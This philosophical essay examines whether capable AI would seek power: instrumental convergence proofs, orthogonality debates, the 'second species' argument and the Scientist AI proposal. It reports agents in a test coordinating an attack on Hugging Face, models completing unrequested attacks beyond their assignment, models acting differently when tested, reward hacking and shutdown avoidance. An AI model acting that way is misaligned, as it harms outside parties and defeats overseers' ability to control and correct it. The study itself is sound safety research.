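Gallow's main model assumes that no two actions can lead to the same outcome, because a world in which the agent bought the milk differs from one in which it stole the milk, and the agent may care about the difference. Much depends on this assumption, which fits people better than the agents in this debate. An agent with random preferences about every detail of the world is as likely to hate having power as to love it. But an AI that cares only whether a car is red values all worlds with a red car equally, so it will prefer whatever makes the car most certain to be red, by whatever means. Gallow's doubts therefore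 have the least force for the smallest goals.

### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the argument into three claims: power would help agents with many different goals, many agents are likely to pursue it, and they are likely to pursue it to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. He writes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Most people want some money, but few would rob a bank for it, and hardly anybody wants to rule the world.

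He thinks language models have similar scruples. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows that the model understood what a reasonable person would mean by the instruction. According to *Superintelligence 12*, Bostrom's answer is that a superintelligence would also understand this but might not care. A reply in a conversation is also weak evidence of what a model would do during a long task that is scored at the end.

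Thorstad then examines mathematical proofs that agents tend to seek power, mainly one published in 2021 by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Turner and colleagues consider all the ways of assigning a set of rewards to an agent's possible situations. Under most of these assignments, the agent does better by keeping more options open. In a simplified version, an agent can let itself be shut down or continue to any of five other final states. If each of the six states is equally likely to be its favorite, it avoids shutdown five times out of six. They conjecture that such agents would also gather resources at other agents' expense.

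Thorstad objects that avoiding shutdown falls far short of disempowering humanity. He also describes a variation that replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a region of many connected states that the agent can never leave and in which it only does harmless things such as counting sheep. If 95 states are in Dreamland and five are outside, the same counting argument implies that the agent will choose Dreamland 95 times out of 100. Either we can easily remove the danger by telling AI systems about Dreamland, or an agent's behavior doesn't depend on how many states we draw in the diagram. The second is much more plausible, and it makes the original result less alarming.

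This is a strong criticism of the proof, but it isn't evidence that AI systems will avoid seeking power. The bank example works because Thorstad cares about things other than money. An agent that wanted only full shelves would have no such reason to hold back, so a very narrow goal could make it more dangerous than a broad set of ordinary human concerns would.

### When power-seeking is predictable

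*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) replies to Gallow and to an earlier paper by Thorstad. Tarsney defines power as the ability to influence how likely various outcomes are. Like Gallow, he considers an agent whose goals we don't know and represents those goals with random values. But he allows different actions to lead to the same outcome.

If one position lets an agent do everything that another allows and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position also gives the agent more control in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will even accept some risk to get it. Tarsney concedes that real choices are rarely this simple, since most open up some possibilities and close off others.

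He then proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. The proof uses a case like this, with ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise the chance of one outcome to 25% and leaves each of the others at about 8%.

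| Agent | Chance of a good outcome in A | Chance of a good outcome in B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (dislikes only one outcome) | 100% | 92% |
| Hard to please (likes only one outcome) | 11% | 25% |

The first agent chooses A and the second chooses B, so we can't predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals. An agent with small, easily satisfied goals will often resemble the first, wanting the power to prevent a few disasters more than the power to bring about something extraordinary. The power to prevent disasters could be as limited as a lock on the door or as broad as control over everyone who might break in.

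The prediction is much better when absolute power is within reach. An agent that could bring about any outcome with near certainty could bring about the one it likes best, whatever that is. Tarsney concludes that most agents of the kind he models would find such a position tempting, unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power would mean giving up too much. The same two exceptions apply to the gamble for 1.01. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of little use in predicting how future AI systems will behave if they have to live among many strong rivals, as even the most powerful people do. The argument therefore applies best to agents far more capable than everyone around them.

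Tarsney also points out that gaining power doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept whatever any of the others suggested, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power only when they want different things and won't give way.

He doesn't claim that real AI systems will have random goals. His proofs also assume that an agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value for it. An agent with a strong aversion to seizing power would be an exception. But he says that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about.

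### Large means in recent tests

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is a striking real case of AI agents using large means for what may have been a small goal. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test and were supposed to work in isolation. Instead they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) and thought the agents mainly wanted to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

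If METR is right, this fits the means reading well. A score on one test is a narrow goal, and the agents pursued it by attacking a company that had no part in their assignment. We can explain the attack without assuming that they wanted power for its own sake.

Other explanations are possible. The test was about hacking, so the agents were already looking for ways into computer systems and may have paid too little attention to where they were supposed to stop. The 700 agents were communicating, so their decisions weren't independent, and a few early messages may have persuaded many of them. Roughly 500 other agents did not join in, though they came from the same company and were taking the same test. The incident also doesn't show that greater capability was the cause. That would require testing weaker agents in the same situation and finding that they tried less.

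According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's safeguards against misuse for hacking switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an attack that nobody had requested on targets outside its assignment, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Everything took place in a simulation, so no real organization was harmed.

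Astra, the newer model, completed such attacks more than four times as often as Sol, which fits the means reading. But the figures count only completed attacks, so they don't show whether Astra started more attacks or was better at finishing them. The difference could come entirely from skill, if both models started an attack in 40% of runs and Sol finished about 16% of its attempts and Astra 73%. It could also come entirely from how readily the models went beyond their instructions, if both finished half of the attacks they started and Sol started one in about 13% of runs and Astra in 58%.

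Two models also can't establish a trend, because a line through any two different results will rise or fall. Astra and Sol probably differ in many ways besides capability, including what OpenAI rewarded during training, and any of these could explain the gap. A third model might be more capable than both and stay within its assignment every time. To find out whether capability itself leads models to use larger means, testers would need to run the same simulation on many models from several developers, under the same safeguards, and record how many attacks each model started and how many it finished.

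## The claim's part in arguments about superintelligence

Counting a model's attacks shows how it behaves in one simulation. The fear that a superintelligence would take over the world depends on a longer argument, which Ngo sets out in *AGI safety from first principles*. He calls it the "second species" argument, because it ends with humanity as only the second most powerful species on Earth. Unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it, he sees a significant chance that four things will happen:

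1. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
2. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
3. Their goals will be misaligned, meaning that they aim at outcomes people don't want.
4. The AIs will gain control of humanity's future.

### What each premise needs

| Premise | Reading it needs | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Superintelligence | None | A forecast of technical progress |
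| 2. Large goals | Motive | Training or customers that produce such goals |
| 3. Misalignment | None | The orthogonality thesis, and poor tools for shaping an AI's goals |
| 4. Control | Ability, and usually means | Weak or divided opposition |

Premise 2 is slightly weaker than the motive reading. It requires the most capable systems to have large goals, but capability doesn't have to be the cause. If companies give open-ended work to whichever system is best at it, the premise could be true even if intelligence has no effect on ambition.

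Large goals matter to the argument mainly because control over people would help an agent achieve them. *Distilled—AGI Safety from First Principles*, a reader's summary of Ngo's essay, calls instrumental convergence a hidden assumption behind premise 2. Stating that assumption allows premise 2 to be weaker, because an AI that wants only to keep one car red could also benefit from controlling everyone who might repaint it. The argument therefore needs the ability reading and at least one of the motive and means readings. The means reading can replace the motive reading only for agents whose small goals make control worth the risk.

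Suppose we grant only the ability reading. The imagined shopkeeper could now reorganize a continent's food supply, and perhaps overpower anyone who objected. It still wants full shelves, and it uses no larger means than the job requires, so it orders milk. Premise 1 is true of this agent, and so is the claim in premise 4 that it could take control. But the argument gives it no reason to take control, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

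Other dangers remain. A person with large goals could give the shopkeeper different instructions, and a small error in its orders could spoil food for millions. Ngo lists harms that don't depend on his argument, including AI-designed weapons and a greater concentration of economic power. If one of the four premises is false, we no longer have reason to worry about the risk that this argument describes, but that doesn't necessarily rule out other existential risks from AGI. *Distilled* goes too far when it concludes that we would no longer have reason to worry about any existential risk from AGI.

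In the conclusion of *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo says he is most confident in premise 1, then 4, then 3, and least confident in premise 2, each on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. He gives no figures, but if they were 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% in that order, the chance that all four premises are true would be their product, about 30%. Someone who accepted the other figures but gave premise 2 only 15% would put that chance below 8%.

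He worries that he may have thought of AIs too much as people, but doesn't see how to avoid it. We expect intelligence to matter because it mattered so much in human history, but he thinks people also succeeded because of "our relentless drive to survive and thrive". An intelligent AI might lack that drive.

### Two meanings of intelligence

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make the most exact charge of conflation in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021). They reduce the case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

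In the prediction of superintelligence, they take "intelligence" to mean a greater degree of the general intelligence people have, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. In the orthogonality thesis, they take it to mean instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

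Instrumental intelligence could be compatible with any goal even if general intelligence, which includes it, isn't. Similarly, lawyers type, and people can type at any speed whatever their knowledge of law, but it doesn't follow that an excellent lawyer might know no law.

Müller and Cannon then try giving the word "intelligence" one meaning throughout. If it means general intelligence, they doubt the orthogonality thesis, because people reconsider their goals, sometimes on ethical grounds. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could decide to do something better, and a superintelligence should be able to reconsider its goals too.

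If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, Müller and Cannon doubt that the system would be dangerous. Programs already play Go better than any human, but they are no threat because they take account of nothing beyond the board. A dangerous program would have to take account of its wider situation, including that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to follow orders, with a general, who decides which battles matter and may give one up to win the war. A dangerous AI would have to reason like the general. They ask why an AI that could reconsider that much would stop before reconsidering its final goal.

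They illustrate the problem with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. On the usual account, they say, the program can work out that robbing a bank would let it bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances of winning. Yet it supposedly can't think that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider this line between possible and impossible thoughts arbitrary.

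### Häggström's four cases

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied the same year in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon had listed four ways a superintelligence might keep a bad goal, and Häggström addresses each in turn.

Häggström rejects the idea that a superintelligence might be unable to reflect on its goals, because it by definition exceeds people in virtually every domain of interest, including ethics. He is clearly right, so defenders of the argument can't rely on this inability.

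A superintelligence might be able to reflect on its goals but not do so. Häggström thinks it would often reflect on its instrumental goals, since choosing good ones is a large part of being intelligent. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal, and suspects that the answer depends on the system's design. People reflect on their final goals more than other animals do, but he calls it a wild extrapolation to infer from this that a superintelligence would do so even more.

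A superintelligence might reflect on its goal and never change it. Most of his reply concerns this case. A paperclip maximizer that wonders whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal needs a standard for comparing the two. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, its standard is still the number of paperclips, and switching would nearly always be a mistake by that measure.

There are exceptions. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the maximizer does so, the stronger AI will build and maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips. The maximizer changes its goal because this produces more paperclips.

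Finally, the AI might change its goal but not act on the new one. Häggström dismisses this possibility because he defines an AI's goals as what it acts to achieve. Under this definition, an AI could still write an excellent essay against turning people into paperclips and then keep turning them into paperclips. Häggström would say that its goal had never changed, so it would count as an AI that reflects on its goal and keeps it.

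He also answers the puzzle about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider anything we can, but it may reject some of what we believe, just as greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He then suggests that "keeping a promise is better than breaking it" is false for the Go program, because to such a program "better" means winning more games. He doesn't need this odd claim, because the program could understand what people mean by "better", agree that keeping promises is better in that sense, and still have no motivation to keep them.

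### What survives of the charge

Readers made the same point in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, an online discussion that one of the paper's authors opened. One author defended an item on the AlphaGo+++ list by saying that, on their interpretation, the orthogonality thesis means an agent "cannot consider this". A reader replied that agents can consider any proposition without being motivated by it. The reader is right, because Bostrom's thesis does not limit what an agent can think about.

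The objection that the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses fails, because both can be true when the word means skill at reaching goals in many situations, including skill at thinking about ethics.

One reader shows how a fully human mind could think like AlphaGo+++. In the example, you are certain that everyone you love is in a secret prison, that the people around you are unconscious simulations, and that the prisoners will go free only if white wins a particular game of Go. You would happily bribe whoever was playing black, so a ruthless focus on one game doesn't require a narrow mind. But you care about the game only because of the prisoners, and you would stop caring if you learned that the prison was a hoax. AlphaGo+++ has no further reason for pursuing the win, so no similar discovery could make it stop.

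Müller and Cannon also ask why goals would stay fixed, which is harder to dismiss. Häggström's paperclip maximizer keeps its goal because it has only one and judges everything by it. An agent with several conflicting wants has no single standard, and reflection could change how it balances them. Another reader imagines an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent and remain loyal to their countries, while people with other combinations of views give them up after thinking about them. Nobody knows which kind of goal training tends to produce.

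The two-premise argument also infers too readily that what could happen will happen. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that writers on AI risk defend a claim about what is theoretically possible and then use it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. That objection is fair against anyone who relies on orthogonality alone, but Ngo gives separate reasons to expect misaligned goals, such as our poor tools for shaping an AI's goals. Müller and Cannon's first premise has a similar problem. A reader pointed out that most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence could escape human control, not that it definitely would. One of the authors agreed that the argument might need a different structure.

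### Whether competition would leave goals alone

The 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible, but argues that realistic training, self-modification and competition would be unlikely to produce one. Drawing on the philosopher Nick Land, it claims that agents valuing intelligence for its own sake would outcompete those valuing it only as a way to get something else.

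The main reason is that keeping a goal like making paperclips takes extra work. "Paperclip" is a human-scale idea, and an agent that comes to understand the world in very different terms has to keep translating it into those terms. The agent must also go on treating paperclips as all-important after it works out that an accident of training made it want them, and resist changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. A rival that simply wants to become more intelligent avoids this work.

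Even if these burdens are small, they can decide a long contest, though they hardly affect a short one. Suppose they make the paperclip agent fall 1% further behind its rival in each round of growth. The agent is still 90% as large as the rival after ten rounds, but only 37% as large after 100 and less than 1% as large after 500.

The strongest objection, according to the essay, is that an agent with a petty goal could win early and end the competition. The essay replies that such an agent would still need great intelligence to hold its position, because it would have to watch for new threats and control its own descendants. That is plausible, but the agent could develop this intelligence as a means to making more paperclips. If it did so slightly inefficiently, there would be no rivals to overtake it.

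One reader doubts that competition favors intelligence at all, since ants are enormously successful and a world of cheap, easily copied software might favor huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents. The essay's author replies that ants don't compete with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than ants could adapt. This is a good answer about ants, but it is less convincing when applied to software that can adapt in hours.

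The essay's evidence comes from human history, in which old drives have led to new projects. The wish to explore the next valley led people to map the early universe, and the wish for status led to a rocket company. But people who build rockets still eat, flirt and compete for status, so it is hard to tell whether their final goals changed or only their means.

If the essay is right, it undermines the orthogonality thesis but supports premise 2. More intelligence is an open-ended goal, so the essay's view is a version of the motive reading. The essay doesn't claim that humans would be safe, since they might be in the way. It lists findings that would count against its view, including self-modifying systems that protect whatever goals they started with. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models dislike futures in which their preferences have reversed, which is slight evidence for this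 kind of goal protection, though those models weren't modifying themselves.

### Whether a superintelligence would have to be moral

Häggström says his own reply would fail if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and any such agent that knows them acts on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it holds, the paperclip maximizer would discover that its goal was wrong and give it up. He admits that his defense is partly circular, since it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of that kind. He doubts the Tall Order but can't rule it out, so he concludes that the possibility lowers the risk without removing it.

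In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung argues that even a strong link between moral judgment and motivation wouldn't protect us. He examines moral internalism, the view that anybody who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has some motivation to do it. In a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the nature of morality accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41% accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are less likely than others to be internalists, so the true share is probably lower.

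His argument relies on amoralists, people who understand morality very well but feel no motivation to follow it. A professor of ethics, for example, might give excellent advice and not care about any of it. Internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say she isn't making genuine moral judgments because she uses words like "ought" without fully meaning them. An AI could likewise say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism implies only that the AI didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung observes "is not comforting".

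An opponent could answer that an agent unable to make genuine moral judgments lacks some moral knowledge, and so isn't fully superintelligent. But this only makes the definition of superintelligence stricter. An AI that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion would be no less dangerous if it didn't meet that definition.

Dung also considers the view that moral skill and general intelligence develop together. The philosopher Peter Railton suggests that learning to notice what matters ethically may be hard to separate from learning to notice what matters at all. In a shorter version of *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung gives the example that few of the leading scientists of the 20th century supported the Nazis, though Werner Heisenberg was an exception. Dung accepts that a superintelligence might be the best moral reasoner there is. But if you want your football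 team to win, you have a reason not to become someone who supports the other team, and an AI has the same kind of reason to keep its goal, whatever it knows about ethics.

Dung finds some positive evidence for orthogonality in reinforcement learning. Developers can train a powerful system to maximize almost any score, including one in a simple video game. Some systems have learned to circle endlessly collecting points instead of playing the game as its designers intended. This shows that the same kind of skill can serve very different scores, but not that such a system wants the score. Dung leaves open whether developers could produce a superintelligence's broad skills with just any reward.

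A moral superintelligence wouldn't necessarily have small goals. Häggström recalls Bostrom's discussion of the possibility that the correct morality is to maximize pleasure. An AI that acted on this morality would have a far larger goal than the AI that wants a red car. It would have reason to convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which humanity keeps the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximize pleasure.

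The mathematician Stuart Armstrong suggested to Häggström that one could compare these views by how many final goals an agent could end up with after unlimited reflection. Under the orthogonality thesis, there are nearly as many end points as goals. Under the Tall Order, the only end point is the true morality, and on Land's view it is more intelligence. If the number is somewhere in between, developers would have to start an AI close enough to a good end point.

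### A capable system without goals

If ability and motive are separate, developers could try to build ability without motive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world instead of acting on it. One part would generate theories to explain data. The other would answer questions with probabilities and estimate how reliable its answers are. If someone asked whether a drug would work, the system would give a probability and the reasons for it, but it would have no goal that depended on whether anyone took the drug.

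The proposal removes premise 2 and leaves premise 1 alone. Bengio and colleagues think this is safer than trying to give an agent good goals, because nobody yet knows how to do that reliably. They fear that an agent with superhuman capabilities would be dangerous even if it had no unusual ambitions, only ordinary human flaws and an ordinary wish to survive.

The proposed uses of a Scientist AI are helping scientists, researching how to build safer superintelligence, and checking the actions of other AIs. To check a proposed action, it would estimate the probability that the action causes harm, and block the action if that probability was too high.

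The permitted probability would have to be very low for agents that take many actions. Suppose the guardrail allows any action with less than a one in 10,000 chance of serious harm. An agent that takes 10,000 independent actions, each just under that limit, has about a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once. A guardrail for long projects would therefore have to track risk across the whole plan.

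A system without goals could still influence the world through its answers. If it predicts that a candidate will win an election, the prediction may help that candidate. Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system answer as if it didn't exist or had no effect on events. They would also train it on an objective with a single best solution that doesn't depend on what happens in the world after it answers. They argue that more computing power should bring the system closer to that solution and so make it safer. They cite evidence that current systems instead become more prone to deception as computing power increases.

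The Scientist AI proposal is a research plan, and its safety depends on whether the finished system would really lack goals. Even if it had none, someone could ask it each morning which of a million plans would most probably make them rich, then carry out the best one. The person and the system together would be a very capable agent. The proposal could prevent an AI from developing large goals of its own, but it wouldn't stop people from using the AI to pursue theirs.

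### Testing what a system can do and what it does

Evaluators increasingly treat what an AI can do and how it tends to behave as separate questions. According to *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, people would lose control of an AI only if it had both strong capabilities and a propensity, or tendency, to use them to take control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes the same distinction and describes research on propensities as the study of how often and why AI systems use abilities that could undermine control. Citing the International AI Safety Report, it judges that evidence of these abilities is growing but that the abilities are not yet sufficient for a loss of control.

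The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes harmful capability evaluations as tests of whether a system has particularly dangerous knowledge or skills. Such tests don't show whether the system would use those skills without being asked. The report also warns that models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently than in ordinary use. This is especially a problem for tests of conduct, since a model may behave well only because it detects the test.

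Another reason conduct is harder to test than capability is that misbehavior can be too rare to show up in a test. A model that breaks into a secure system once has shown that it can. But if it behaves well in 3,000 tasks, evaluators can conclude only, with about 95% confidence, that it misbehaves less than once in 1,000 tasks. If it misbehaved once in 2,000 tasks and did a million tasks a day, it would still misbehave 500 times a day.

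Two decisions by OpenAI show the difference between judging what a model can do and judging what it does. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, based on its capabilities. OpenAI released it anyway, but the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Later that month, the company shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

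Restricting access is a sensible response to dangerous skill, because it keeps the skill away from people who would misuse it. It helps much less with a model that exceeds its instructions, since even a trusted user can't be sure what such a model will do. A model that strays outside its task can also do more damage if it is an expert hacker. But neither decision is evidence that GPT-6.1 Astra had large goals, since it might have gone beyond its scope just to finish an ordinary job.

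*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews tests of this kind and scores each on how well it measures what it is meant to measure and whether its results would carry over to ordinary use. It finds that existing studies make a loss of control only weakly plausible. It attributes this to "the immaturity of evaluation science" and warns against concluding that the risk is low.

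*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) divides the problem further, drawing on theories of human crime. It scores motives separately from capabilities such as hacking and sustained work without supervision. Its five motives include curiosity beyond what the system is authorized to explore, self-preservation, and power-seeking, which it defines as efforts to gain control that the designers didn't intend. That definition covers both an AI that wants power for its own sake and one that seeks it to finish a small task. To tell them apart, testers could change the task so that extra control no longer helped, and see whether the AI still tried to get it.
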